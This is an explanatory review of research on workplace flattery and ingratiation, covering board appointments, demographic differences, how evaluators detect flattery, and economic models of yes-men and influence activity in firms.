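If flattery does raise ratings by making managers like the flatterer, it should affect ratings less than it affects liking, because the correlations multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between flattery and liking is 0.45, and the correlation between liking and ratings is 0.4. The correlation between flattery and ratings would then be 0.45 × 0.4, or 0.18. In that case, a manager could become quite fond of a flatterer without the review changing very much. By the same reasoning, flattery should help most where liking counts for most, such as when a manager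 is choosing someone to work with closely or to recommend to a friend.

### Board seats

Recommending someone for a company board is that kind of decision. Large companies appoint outside directors, who aren't employees, to oversee management on behalf of shareholders. Many are chief executives or senior managers elsewhere, and chief executives already on a board often suggest people for vacancies.

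Westphal and Stern surveyed 1,012 managers in January 2000 and looked at which boards they joined over the next two years. They focused on managers who had no board seat yet, and on boards where the manager's own chief executive was a director. This gave them 1,478 manager-board pairs.

Managers who ingratiated themselves more with their chief executive were more likely to get a board seat. Compared with an average manager, someone who challenged him once less in a year, complimented his strategic insight twice more and did him one extra personal favour had a 64% higher chance of joining one of his boards. Stern told Kellogg Insight's *Ingratiating Behavior Provides Alternative Path to the Boardroom* (2008), "We were surprised by the sheer magnitude of the effect." The 64% is a relative increase. Managers won a seat in about 9% of the pairings, so a typical manager's chance would rise to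 roughly 15%. Self-promotion had no reliable effect.

To see how ingratiation led to board seats, Westphal and Stern went back in 2002 to directors who served on nominating committees, which choose candidates for a board, and asked which chief executives had recommended whom. Once they took these recommendations into account, ingratiation no longer reliably predicted appointments, as one would expect if it had worked by winning the recommendation. Ingratiation also predicted seats on boards where a fellow director of the chief executive sat. Of the 109 chief executives who answered a question about passing names between boards, 89% said that it was fairly or very common.

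Westphal and Stern (2007), in *Flattery will get you everywhere (especially if you are a male caucasian)*, surveyed 760 outside directors and recorded who gained another board seat over two years at a company where a fellow director was chief executive or sat on the nominating committee. According to a summary by Emerald, an academic publisher, 169 gained at least one. Flattering slightly more, doing one extra favour and disagreeing one time fewer than usual raised the chance of a seat by more than 70%. Giving management advice or information seven times a year instead of twice raised it by about 30%.

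Directors who monitored management closely, for example by criticising its proposals, were less likely to be appointed elsewhere. The selection process therefore rewards directors for pleasing one another and penalises them for scrutinising management, a central part of their job that shareholders rely on outside directors to do.

### Women and ethnic minorities

In the 2007 study, 20 of the 131 women (15%) received an appointment, against 149 of the 629 men (24%). Among directors from ethnic minorities, 11 of 81 (14%) did. These percentages are unadjusted, but Westphal and Stern also found that women and minorities gained less than white men from the same amount of ingratiation or advice. "Women and minorities just have to kiss up more," Westphal said in *Butter Your Way to the Top*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article. The study also found that women and minorities lost more than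 white men for the same amount of monitoring.

In the 2006 study, by contrast, ingratiation raised the chances of women and ethnic minorities more than those of white men among managers seeking their first board seat. Women and minorities started with a lower chance, but those who ingratiated themselves a great deal had largely closed the gap. In both studies, women and minorities needed to flatter more than white men to have the same chance, but the studies differ on how much additional flattery raised that chance.

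Both results might be right. Every chief executive in the 2006 sample was a white man, and Westphal and Stern argue that such a man would find it easier to recommend someone unlike himself if that person had already shown deference. A director who already has a seat has met that condition, so more deference may add less. But this explanation is a guess made to fit both results. The 2006 finding also rests on few people, since only about 8% of the pairings involved a woman or a member of an ethnic minority.

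Women's prospects once they are on a board look less bleak in company records. *Is there Bias in the Boardroom* (Dasgupta and Homroy, 2018) followed directors of American companies from their first board appointment to their second, and found that women were more likely than comparable men to get a second seat, and got better seats sooner. *Unequal in the Spotlight* (Frankort, Fernandez-Mateo and Brands, 2025) covered everyone who served on the board of a FTSE 100 company, one of the hundred largest on the London stock market, between 2010 and 2017. On average, women were more likely than men to gain further seats. But serving on a more prominent board raised men's chances and lowered women's, so women were at a disadvantage at the most prominent companies.

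Neither of these studies measured ingratiation, so they can't show whether flattery helps women less than men. They are evidence against a general rule that sitting women directors fare worse than men. The British companies were under growing pressure to appoint women, which may have created a demand for women directors that barely existed when Westphal and Stern sent out their surveys.

### How far to trust the board studies

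The board figures are much larger than the meta-analyses would suggest for careers, and they come from one small group of researchers. Westphal also co-wrote the survey of directors who thought warmly about a colleague before meeting him. Few academics can persuade a thousand senior executives to describe how they treat their bosses, so the work is hard for others to repeat. Independent researchers have mostly used public records of appointments, which don't record flattery.

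About 42% of the managers whom Westphal and Stern contacted in 2000 replied. As far as public records show, those who didn't reply had similar backgrounds and worked at similar companies to those who did, but nobody can check whether they flattered their chief executives as much. If the most embarrassed flatterers didn't reply, the results could be off in either direction, depending on whether their flattery had worked.

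### Is ingratiation really the cause?

Ingratiation and ratings could be correlated even if flattery had no effect on ratings, because an employee whose boss rates her well has good reason to like him, and people compliment those they like. Wayne and Liden's six-month study and Westphal and Stern's two-year follow-up help address this possibility because they measured ingratiation before the outcome. But a good relationship may have started long before the first questionnaire. Westphal and Stern therefore also accounted for whether the manager and chief executive were friends and how often they socialised, and ingratiation still predicted appointments.

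Experiments address reverse causation more directly because the researchers decide who flatters. In Wayne and Ferris's laboratory study, the researchers scripted the subordinate's flattery, so the student supervisors' liking for him couldn't have caused it. Higgins and colleagues found correlations in laboratory studies at least as high as those in workplaces, which makes it unlikely that reverse causation explains the whole effect. Reverse causation can also hide an effect. Employees who know they are doing badly have more need to ingratiate themselves, as participants did in the 1965 experiment with incompetent subordinates. If many of them do so, the people who flatter most will include some of the worst performers, and the raw correlation will understate how much flattery helps each of them.

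A second possibility is that both measurements come from the same person. A manager who likes the analyst may remember her as warm and agreeable and also score her work generously, even if she never flattered him. The bank study avoided this by asking employees about their behaviour and supervisors for the ratings. Westphal and Stern got nearly the same results whether they used managers' own reports of ingratiation or the chief executives' reports. Their outcome was also an appointment on the public record, so it didn't depend on anyone's memory.

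The hardest possibility to rule out is that ingratiators really are more useful. A favour helps the manager whatever its motive, and he may be right to give an analyst credit for tidying his spreadsheet. Three of the thirteen questions in Westphal and Stern's ingratiation measure cover favours, personal advice or help with a strategic matter outside the manager's own area. *Ingratiating with bosses for favourable performance ratings* (2022), a study of 180 customer service teams in Pakistan's hospitality industry, found that helping within the team, together with members' sense that it was safe to speak up, accounted for the whole link between ingratiation and ratings. The supervisors may therefore have been rewarding good colleagues. But the data are correlational, and people who help their teammates may also tend to be pleasant to the boss.

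Two results count against the idea that flatterers advance only because they are more useful. Westphal and Stern found that ingratiation made no reliable difference to appointments at other large companies, to which the chief executive had no connection. If flatterers were simply better managers, those boards should have wanted them too. In Peck and Levashina's interview studies, other-focused tactics had a corrected correlation of 0.21 with the score when the interviewer gave it, and only 0.09 when an observer did. An observer should notice a better candidate as easily as an interviewer would, but the candidate hasn't been trying to charm the observer. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the two groups of studies may differ in other ways.

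Moser, Ebner and colleagues found something similar in a meta-analysis of self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to the company one is in. Across 35 samples, self-monitoring had a correlation of 0.12 with job performance, driven mainly by supervisors' ratings. This evidence is indirect, because self-monitoring is only a trait that makes ingratiation easier, but it suggests that people who are good at managing impressions improve their ratings more than their work.

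In studies of ordinary offices, the employees who flatter their managers are mostly the same ones who do them favours, so part of the 0.17 is probably a fair return for help the manager actually received. Nobody has measured how large that part is. The cleanest test would vary whom an employee has reason to please while keeping the work the same, as economists have since done with Chinese civil servants.

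## Why do evaluators reward flattery, and when do they see through it?

Flattery raises ratings mostly by making the evaluator like the flatterer, an effect psychologists explain in several ways. People tend to like those who seem to like them. They want to think well of themselves, and a compliment helps. They prefer people who share their opinions, and many feel bound to return a kindness. All four could apply to the analyst's manager, who hears the compliments on Tuesday and gives the review on Friday.

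### Why the target believes it

A compliment can work in two ways that are hard to separate. The manager may infer that the analyst thinks highly of him, and like her in return. Or he may enjoy the idea that his slides were clear, and feel warmly towards whoever told him so.

In 2002 Roos Vonk compared people who were flattered with people who watched someone else being flattered. Those who were flattered found the flatterer more credible and judged the flatterer more favourably than the onlookers did. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, attribute this difference to self-image. Most people already think fairly well of themselves, so praise matches what they believe and gives them little reason to question the motive. The analyst's manager probably liked his slides before she praised them, but a colleague who thought they were ordinary hears her say something untrue and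 wonders why.

Bystanders are also biased. In four experiments, participants watched a salesperson compliment another customer's dress sense. Chan and Sengupta argue in *Observing flattery* that onlookers compare themselves with the person who received the compliment, even when it seems sincere. Their gut reaction may be hostile even if they approve on reflection, and according to HKUST (2016), the Hong Kong university that publicised the work, envy drives that reaction. So the gap between targets and bystanders comes partly from the target's vanity and partly from the bystander's envy, and neither judges the flatterer reliably.

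Researchers can use a computer to test whether flattery works when the flatterer can't like anybody. B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, neutral feedback, or praise they knew had nothing to do with their performance. People who received the meaningless praise felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than those who received neutral feedback, and they reacted much like those who received sincere praise. This suggests that a compliment can work even when no admiration lies behind it. However, Nass believed that people treat computers as if they were human, out of habit, so the participants may have responded to the computer's apparent liking.

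Later results are mixed. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, a study of simulated onlookers, cites one experiment that found the effect only in people with a lot of computer experience, and another in which flattery again improved people's impressions of the computer.

### Praise that people know is insincere

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested obvious flattery by giving people a department store leaflet that praised the reader's fashion sense, although the store did not know how any reader dressed. According to HKUST's summary (2010), they distinguish an explicit attitude, which a person controls consciously, from an implicit one, which forms automatically and outside awareness.

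In one experiment, some participants had only five seconds to answer each question, which left little time to think about the store's motives. They rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably than people with unlimited time. Chan and Sengupta conclude that the flattery pleased both groups, and that people with more time corrected for the flattery but still felt the pleasure.

In another, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. The flattering store's coupon was chosen by 54% of those who decided at once and 80% of those who came back three days later. Chan and Sengupta suggest that the suspicion becomes harder to recall while the good feeling stays. The manager could recognise the analyst's remark as flattery on Tuesday, discount it, and still feel well disposed to her when he writes the review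 on Friday.

Reading that the store had a narrow range and high prices lowered participants' considered opinion of it but not their automatic one. The leaflet had less effect on people who had first written about one of their own good qualities. This supports the vanity explanation, since people who already feel good about themselves have less need for a compliment.

One of these studies used 55 students, according to HKUST, and studies that small tend to exaggerate the effects they find. A manager is also in a very different position from someone reading a leaflet. He hears from the analyst every day, so fresh remarks may keep reminding him of his suspicion, but a compliment on slides he made is also much easier to believe than praise in a leaflet.

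More recent work supports the general idea but doesn't repeat the three-day test. In *Sincere praise and flattery* (2023), participants received praise from faces on a screen. They rated flattery as less reliable than sincere praise, but it still made them happier and made them like the face more than the control condition did. The higher participants scored on a measure of praise-seeking, the less their liking for a face depended on whether its praise was sincere or flattering (correlation −0.42, in a small sample).

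### Agreement and obligation

Opinion conformity works mainly because people like those who think as they do. The judges in the Lyon experiment gained nothing by favouring agreement, but many rewarded it anyway. To measure how much, Robin and colleagues also ran a version in which contestants could not change their opinions, and the judges always knew which version they were in. The table shows how many percentage points each advantage added to a contestant's chance of winning, compared with ranking second on the same measure.

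| Contestant had | Opinions were fixed | Contestants could change opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Closest opinion to the judge's | 22.5 | 9.7 |
| Best quiz score | 31.8 | 34.7 |

When opinions were fixed, sharing the judge's view of a carbon tax or a piece of reggae helped a contestant about 70% as much as doing best in the quiz. Agreement helped about as much in groups with a single best scorer, so the effect doesn't seem to be only a reasonable way of breaking ties, which were common because the quiz had just two questions.

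Once judges knew that contestants could change their answers, the value of agreement fell by more than half. Robin and colleagues think that judges like people who really resemble them and are wary of people who may be pretending. Some of the fall may simply be because contestants had moved their answers towards the judge's, so the answers lay closer together and the closest one stood out less. The judges also couldn't see who had changed their answers, so a contestant who had agreed with the judge from the start lost as much credit as one who had just switched.

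Even at the lower figure, agreement earned the contestant with the closest opinion about three euro cents a round. Of the 71 judges the researchers could classify, 21 responded only to the quiz, 24 to both the quiz and opinions, 11 only to opinions and 15 to neither. A contestant who moved closer to the opinion of a randomly chosen judge therefore had about an even chance of meeting one who responded to opinions.

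The conservative contestants who softened their views on immigration may also have read the judges correctly. When opinions were fixed, judges penalised disagreement on immigration more than disagreement on music. They also penalised contestants who were more conservative than themselves more than those who were less conservative. Both differences are only marginally significant.

Robin and colleagues think judges also favored the best scorer out of gratitude. In a further version, a judge's earnings rose with the contestants' total quiz score. The contestants had already answered the questions when the judge picked a winner, so choosing the best scorer could not earn the judge any more. Yet the best scorer's advantage grew by another 18 to 25 percentage points. The advantage of stating an opinion close to the judge's did not change reliably.

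Westphal told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that people feel strong pressure to return favours. Flatterers can benefit from this pressure too. Rogers and colleagues cite research in which people who receive compliments feel indebted and repay them with favourable treatment. Refusing a direct request is also immediately awkward for the manager, whereas complaints about an unfair favour come later or never. The manager could therefore rate the analyst generously because she tidied his spreadsheet, without liking her any better. A study that traces the effect of ingratiation only through liking would miss this.

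### How flatterers give themselves away

People notice flattery most easily when they can compare how someone treats different people. Vonk (1998), in *The slime effect*, reports five experiments on how people judge someone who is pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates, which the Dutch call licking upward and kicking downward. Participants judged such a person extremely dislikeable and slimy. Pleasantness towards superiors was enough to make them suspect an ulterior motive, and rudeness to subordinates confirmed their suspicion. They spotted the pattern without prompting, however much time they had to think.

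In one of the experiments, participants also wrongly perceived a person as more likeable towards superiors than towards others. People seem to expect this pattern, so they may suspect an employee who is pleasant to everyone of flattering the boss. In *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (1999), Vonk asked 129 people to rate 20 behaviours. They gave less credit for likeable behaviours directed at a superior than for those directed at a subordinate.

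The manager is badly placed to make this comparison because he sees how the analyst treats him but may never see how she treats the intern. The people who see both are usually below her, and he doesn't ask them when he writes the review. *When Managers Kiss Up and Kick Down*, from the German business school WHU, describes Gerpott and Van Quaquebeke's theory of why the two habits go together. They propose that middle managers who take their feelings out on their staff save the energy they need to charm their superiors. They also expect the strategy to work less well the longer a manager uses it.

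Flatterers also hide their motive better when they have political skill, the ability to read other people at work and influence them without seeming to try. In 2007 Darren Treadway and colleagues found that supervisors were less likely to recognise ingratiation when it came from politically skilled subordinates. Supervisors who did recognise it rated the subordinate lower on working well with others. The same compliment can therefore raise one employee's rating and lower another's, which may partly explain why the average effect of ingratiation is so modest.

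### The flattery that gets through

In *Stealthy Footsteps to the Boardroom*, Stern and Westphal (2010) surveyed managers and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies to learn what skilled flatterers do differently. They found that subtler forms of ingratiation were more likely to lead to a seat on another company's board. As in their earlier work, the seat came through a colleague's recommendation.

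Arguing before agreeing, one of the seven tactics they identified, disguises the motive and makes the agreement more rewarding to the manager. If the analyst had said that the forecast looked high, listened to her manager's reasons and then agreed, he would have had evidence that she thinks for herself and the pleasure of persuading her. Other tactics listed in Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Sweet Talk* (2010) rely on similarity. The flatterer agrees with the manager's values before agreeing with his opinions, praises those values to the manager's friends, or mentions a shared religious organisation or political party.

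Managers and directors with backgrounds in politics, law or sales used these tactics more, and so did people from upper-class families. Stern thinks this is because flattery and agreement are routine in those jobs and in upper-class social life. If so, people become good at subtle flattery through practice. Kellogg Insight suggests this helps explain why so few top managers come from engineering or accounting.

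An alert evaluator therefore changes the kind of flattery around him more than the amount. Suppose 100 employees flatter a manager, half clumsily and half skilfully, and he sees through 40 of the clumsy ones and 5 of the skilful ones. Of the 55 he misses, 45 (82%) are skilful. If those 55 go on to a second, equally alert manager, 95% of the flatterers who get past both will be skilful. These numbers are invented, but the skilful share will rise whenever skill makes flattery harder to detect.

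The manager may also wrongly conclude that flatterers are easy to spot and that he is good at spotting them, because 40 of the 45 he caught were clumsy and he gets no feedback about the ones he missed. Sincere flatterers, such as the directors who dwelt on what they had in common with a colleague before a meeting, are even harder for him to spot because they believe most of what they say.

There is no good estimate of how often real managers see through flattery from their own staff. Noticing the compliments doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from rewarding it. The chief executives in Westphal and Stern's 2006 survey were well aware of their managers' compliments but still recommended the most ingratiating managers for board seats. They must have either missed the motive or not minded it.

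### What onlookers think of the boss

Rogers and colleagues studied how rewarding a flatterer affects a leader's reputation among onlookers. They first surveyed 105 professionals in Singapore, of whom 72 had seen a co-worker flatter their boss. Of those 72, 39% had seen the boss grant the flatterer a favour, often help with a promotion, and 39% thought the boss didn't realise what the flatterer was after.

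In a laboratory study, 164 people prepared a short video presentation in competition for a $10 bonus. Each saw a chat in which a rival, invented by the researchers, told the experimenter "You must be really smart!" and asked for tips. When the experimenter gave the tips, participants rated her as more naive (2.69 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.89 when she refused) and the laboratory as less fair (4.10 versus 5.17). They were also less willing to take part in another of her studies. They did not see her as less competent, perhaps because her tips were good.

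People seem to react to flattery differently from other kinds of favouritism. In another study, 802 employed people imagined their own boss deciding whether to recommend someone for a promotion. When the candidate had flattered the boss, participants rated a boss who agreed as much more naive than one who refused (3.33 against 1.80). When the candidate was the boss's nephew, the difference was small and unreliable, apparently because people assume that a boss who helps his nephew does so knowingly. Recommending either candidate made the boss look less competent.

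The evidence that flattery itself makes a boss look naive is weaker than these figures suggest. In a study of 590 people, some imagined a candidate who had only made small talk, asking about the boss's week and wishing him a good day. When the boss granted this candidate's later request, his naivety rating still rose by 1.17 points, compared with 1.59 after gushing praise of his work, so most of the effect appeared without any flattery. Ratings of his competence fit the theory better. They fell sharply when he rewarded gushing praise, less when he rewarded a deserved compliment, and not reliably when he rewarded small talk.

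Bosses who grant a flatterer a favour look naive even if they show that they have seen through the flattery. In one version of the scenario, the boss remarked that the person "never gave me the time of day" before the promotion. The remark helped the boss only if he refused the favour. If he granted it, people thought him almost exactly as naive as a boss who had suspected nothing (4.01 against 4.12).

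In research described by Fortune (2016), people new to a job thought better of a supervisor after seeing an employee flatter him, but the effect disappeared for people who had worked there longer and for contractors over whom he had no power. Newcomers know little about the boss and need to learn quickly, so they probably take the flattery as a sign that he is worth liking. Rogers and colleagues similarly found that an unfamiliar leader seemed warmer after rewarding a flatterer, while an established one did not.

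The main finding held up across repeated studies, some of them preregistered, with plans published in advance. But one team ran them all, and most participants were imagining a scene or judging a stranger. In a survey of 124 business students about their real bosses, students gave lower competence ratings to bosses who they said rewarded flattery more. However, students who already disliked a boss may have been more likely to remember the boss falling for flattery.

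A boss who rewards flattery may also put off only the people who lose out by it. In an online study, 464 people saw an evaluator promote, or refuse to promote, an average performer who had flattered him. Participants could then sign up for up to ten more studies with the same evaluator. Those who had been competing for the promotion signed up for an average of 6.9 if he had promoted the flatterer and 8.5 if he had refused. Those with nothing at stake signed up for about the same number either way (7.8 and 7.9), although they too thought him more naive if he had promoted the flatterer.

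## Why can an employer who wants the truth end up paying for agreement?

A manager who enjoys compliments may overpay a flatterer, and a manager who likes people with his own opinions may overpay someone who pretends to share them. Economists have shown that a manager with neither weakness can also end up paying for agreement if he needs information that he can't check.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, derived this from ordinary self-interest. Suppose the manager asks the analyst to estimate next year's sales in a region he knows little about. The harder she works, the more accurate her estimate, but he can't see how hard she works. On a flat salary she has no financial reason to do more than glance at the figures. He would like to pay her for accuracy, but nobody will know the real figure when he decides her bonus, so he can only judge her estimate against his own rough impression.

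The employer can use his own impression to judge the analyst's work. Careful work brings her estimate closer to the truth and, because his impression is also an attempt at the truth, closer on average to his impression. He therefore pays her more the closer her report comes to what he thinks, which gives her a reason to work. But if she has some idea of what he thinks, she can also earn more by moving her report toward it.

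The analyst wants to agree with the manager only because he has to find some way of paying her to work. Neither of them is vain. He would rather hear the truth, and she doesn't need to charm him or even like him.

### A worked example

Sales figures for the region are in millions of dollars above or below an ordinary year. The analyst's finding is the true figure plus her error. The manager's impression is the true figure plus his error, and her guess of his impression is that impression plus some noise. Suppose the true figure, the two errors and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The analyst's pay falls as the squared gap between her report and his impression grows.

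| What the analyst could report | Weight on her own finding | Weight on her guess of his view |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the truth | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Best-paid report | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An honest analyst also gives her manager's view some weight, because he knows something about sales. To estimate the truth, she weights each piece of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The starting expectation of an ordinary year and her own finding each have a precision of 1. Her guess of his view contains both his error and her misreading of him, so its precision is only 0.5. The precisions add up to 2.5, so her finding gets a weight of 1/2.5 = 0.4 and her guess gets 0.5/2.5 = 0.2.

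To earn the most, she predicts his impression instead. Call the weights *a* for her finding and *b* for her guess. The smallest expected gap comes from solving two equations:

2*a* + *b* = 1

*a* + 3*b* = 2

On the left, 2 and 3 are the variances of her finding and her guess, and 1 is the covariance between the finding and the guess. The numbers on the right are the covariances of her finding and her guess with his impression. The solution is *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6. If her finding is −1 and she guesses that his impression is +2, her honest estimate is 0, an ordinary year, but the report that pays her most is +1, a good year.

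The manager can anticipate this. If he knows the weights, he can subtract 0.6 times his own impression from her report and scale up what remains. But he can't remove the errors in her guess of his view, so he is left with her finding plus three times that noise. The error variance is 10, compared with 1 for her finding alone. With only his own impression, the variance of his estimate of sales is 0.50. An honest best estimate from the analyst would lower it to 0.36, while the report that earns her the most lowers it to 0.48, about a sixth of the improvement.

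The more accurately the worker can guess the employer's opinion, the less he learns from her report. If she has no idea what he thinks, the report that pays her best is half her finding, which is also her best estimate of the truth, so she reports honestly. If she knows exactly what he thinks, she repeats his opinion and he learns nothing.

Guessing what her manager thinks also weakens the analyst's reason to investigate. Without a guess, doing the research reduces the expected squared gap between her report and his impression from 2 to 1.5. With a guess, it reduces the gap from 0.67 to 0.60, so the same research earns her less than a seventh as much. If she has already done the research, learning what he thinks cuts the gap from 1.5 to 0.6. If the two tasks take equally long, she gains more from learning what he thinks than from doing the research.

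### Weaker bonuses and more decisions at the top

Prendergast concluded that firms may do better without incentive contracts, because they need workers to be honest as well as hard-working. The example shows how honesty can make up for lost effort. An analyst on a flat salary has no reason to shade her finding. Even if carelessness raised its error variance from 1 to 10, it would give the manager as much information as the shaded report of an analyst on a bonus. Economists usually explain weak incentive pay by workers' dislike of risk, but Prendergast found that conformity causes inefficiency even among workers who don't mind risk.

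Prendergast also expected conformity to make decision-making more centralized, because a manager has less reason to rely on a subordinate's report when it contains less information. In the example, the manager would give his own impression ten times the weight of what he could recover from the shaded report, but only 1.25 times the weight of what he could recover from an honest one.

The main theoretical challenge is Ewerhart and Schmitz's *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (2000). It showed that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get a worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully, so the firm doesn't have to choose between the two.

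A contract might remove the shading in the worked example. The manager asks the analyst for two numbers, her finding and her guess of his view. He promises to combine them himself, with weights of 0.2 and 0.6, and to pay her by how close the result comes to his impression. She can't do better than report both numbers truthfully, because he already does the shading for her, and he gets her finding intact.

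This contract also has problems. The manager has to know how accurate each of them is, or he will get the weights wrong. She loses nothing by lying if her two lies cancel out, for example if she overstates her finding by 3 and understates her guess by 1. She also has to tell her boss directly what she thinks he believes. If firms rarely write contracts like this, Prendergast's trade-off may still describe them well, even though an employer could avoid it by using one.

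### Time spent on influence

Prendergast's analyst distorts a report, but employees also try to influence decisions without distorting anything, for instance by lobbying or making themselves look promotable. Economists call this influence activity, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed its costs in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), edited by Alt and Shepsle. It takes up time employees could have spent working and leads their bosses to make worse decisions. The measures a firm takes against it are also costly.

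Milgrom and Roberts argue that bosses can't credibly promise to ignore attempts at influence. Suppose a firm announces that it will promote its most productive analyst, but when the job opens, a less productive colleague has better training for it. Promoting him is then the sensible choice. The analysts can foresee this, so some of them build up their credentials at the expense of their current work. The firm would gain by committing itself to the announced rule beforehand, but employees can persuade a boss to make unjustified exceptions if he has the power to make justified ones.

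Bosses also need information from the people their decisions affect. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which relies on the military to explain what the military needs. Congress understands that the military may have reasons to distort what it reports, but can't tell how much the military's spending requests come from rivalry between the services, personal ambition and real concern for national security. Even if it could, it would still have to work out what the military knows, which Milgrom and Roberts think is impossible.

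Firms therefore reduce what employees can gain by influencing decisions. Milgrom and Roberts point to Japanese firms that promoted largely by seniority, guaranteed key people lifetime employment and kept pay differences small among people of the same age. Employees there could take part in decisions with little of their own pay at stake. But under these policies, less qualified people get important jobs and some of the best employees leave for better pay.

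Tenneco's purchase of Houston Oil and Minerals shows how hard it can be to make an exception to a company's pay policy. Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, meant to run Houston as an independent subsidiary, and Houston had paid its key people large bonuses tied to production. But an executive at Tenneco said the company had to "apply the same standard of compensation to everyone". Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its management and 25% of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that employees in other divisions envied the bonuses, or that Tenneco's executives didn't believe Houston's warnings about cutting them. They are interpreting one case after the fact, and the people who left may have had other reasons.

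Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argued that firms should limit managers' discretion particularly over decisions that matter a great deal to employees and little to the firm. Who gets the corner office is probably one of them. If a fixed rule gives it to the longest-serving employee, nobody has a reason to flatter the manager for it.

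Powell, in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, shows that such rules can be a firm's best response to lobbying, even though they can look like bad management from outside. He adds that if complex decisions attract more lobbying, this may partly explain why firms with better-rated management practices also perform better. Some poorly rated firms may have rigid practices because they face more complex decisions, and copying better-rated firms' practices might not help them.

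### Favouritism and seniority

In both of these theories the boss is fair, at least in intention. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, dropped that assumption and gave the supervisor personal likes and dislikes. The supervisor observes the worker's performance and reports it to the firm, and the report affects the worker's pay. The firm has its own, separate impression of the worker and fines the supervisor when the two differ. The supervisor then inflates or deflates the rating by:

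bias = liking × effect of the rating on the worker's pay / price of bias

Here liking is how much the supervisor values an extra dollar in the worker's pocket, and it is negative for someone he dislikes. Suppose each rating point is worth $1,000 to the worker, the supervisor values that worker's extra dollar at 10 cents, and the price of bias is $200. The bias is then 0.1 × 1,000 / 200, or half a point. A worker he dislikes equally loses half a point, so two people who did the same work end up $1,000 apart. Tying more pay to ratings makes the ratings more biased. If the firm doubles the value of a rating point to $2,000, the gap grows to two points, or $4,000.

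This bias hurts the firm because workers dislike having their pay depend on a supervisor's whims, and because the firm also uses ratings to decide who should do which job. The firm can respond by giving less weight to the supervisor's opinion and more to things he can't distort, such as seniority, which an employee can't gain by flattery. Prendergast and Topel cite a 1984 report that only 14% of non-union firms based layoffs on productivity without regard to seniority. They also describe an economics department that gave tenure to anyone with six refereed articles, including one in a top-five journal, and paid little attention to what senior colleagues thought of the research. Firms adopt such rules knowing that they discard useful information.

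Fining supervisors for bias turns them into yes-men to the firm. A supervisor who expects the firm to compare his rating with its own impression will try to guess that impression. If he expects a performance of 6 and observes an 8, but knows that half of such differences are measurement error, he reports 7, his best guess at the firm's impression, even if he has no favourites. Prendergast and Topel use this to explain why supervisors tend to bunch their ratings together. In the 1993 working-paper version of *Favoritism in Organizations*, they cite yes-men as one reason firms might prefer rigid rules to monitoring supervisors directly.

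However, favouritism doesn't always lead to weaker pay incentives. Supervisors enjoy power over their subordinates' pay, and a firm can charge them for it by paying them less. Prendergast and Topel found that if the firm sets the price supervisors pay for bias well, and bias doesn't put people in the wrong jobs, this gain exactly offsets the extra pay workers need for bearing the risk that bias adds to their pay. The firm then sets incentives as if favouritism didn't exist. If bias does put people in the wrong jobs, the firm raises the price of bias and makes workers' pay more sensitive to the supervisor's report. Weak incentives follow only under further conditions, such as a supervisor who dislikes risk and whom the firm can monitor only poorly. The case for seniority rules therefore depends on how well the firm can discipline its supervisors.

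*Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations* (Rusinowska and Vergopoulos, 2016) models a worker who can get the supervisor to like them more by shifting a stated opinion toward the supervisor's. The stated opinion that pays best lies between the two people's real views, as it usually did in the Lyon experiment. It moves toward the supervisor's view when ratings affect pay more, and back toward the worker's own when bias costs the supervisor more. The worker also puts in less effort. Agreement pays here because the supervisor likes it, but in Prendergast's model it pays because the manager has no better information to judge by. Fairer supervisors would therefore help only with the first problem.

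### When the truth comes out later

Prendergast's result depends on the manager never learning the real figure. If he could wait a year and pay the analyst by how close she came to actual sales, she would earn the most by reporting her best estimate. Tying only part of her pay to the outcome also helps. If half of her bonus depends on matching his impression and half on matching the outcome, the weights in the worked example become 0.3 and 0.4, and he gets just over half the benefit of an honest report instead of a sixth.

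Nyman and Cummins (2007), in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, reached a similar conclusion about employees competing for a promotion. Employees become yes-men when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little further information arrives. One remedy they propose is a bigger pay rise for the winner, whereas Prendergast's firm protects honesty by weakening incentives. A firm therefore can't assume that cutting bonuses will make employees more honest, because the effect depends on how the contest works.

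Block argues in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (2001) that the real problem lies in government, because firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while governments face no such discipline. Bankruptcy would remove firms that handle the problem badly, but a competitor that can't check its analysts' answers has the same problem, and competition doesn't give it the missing information. Milgrom and Roberts also reject the idea that such waste comes only from government, since they expect any concentration of authority to attract attempts to influence it.

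Even a manager who will eventually learn the truth may have reason to withhold her opinion. De Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, studied a worker whose reward depends on the manager's final estimate being close enough to the true value, as when clinical trials show whether a firm designed a drug well. The worker has no reason to slant his report. However, if the manager shares what she knows, he may rely on it and work less. But sharing also saves him from rediscovering what she already knows, so she should share when that makes his search much easier. The more accurate her information is, the less inclined she is to share it, because he is more tempted to rely on it.

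### Bosses who announce their views

In Prendergast's model, a manager who told the analyst his opinion before she started work would leave her no reason to do any. However, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that real bosses with yes-men make their opinions clear. He suggests they may be showing dominance, or may have bosses of their own. If a senior executive judges the manager partly by whether his staff agree with him, the manager wants them to know what to agree with. The manager also wants to look open to dissent, so he discourages it quietly. Hanson extends this to chief executives, who have to impress investors and customers.

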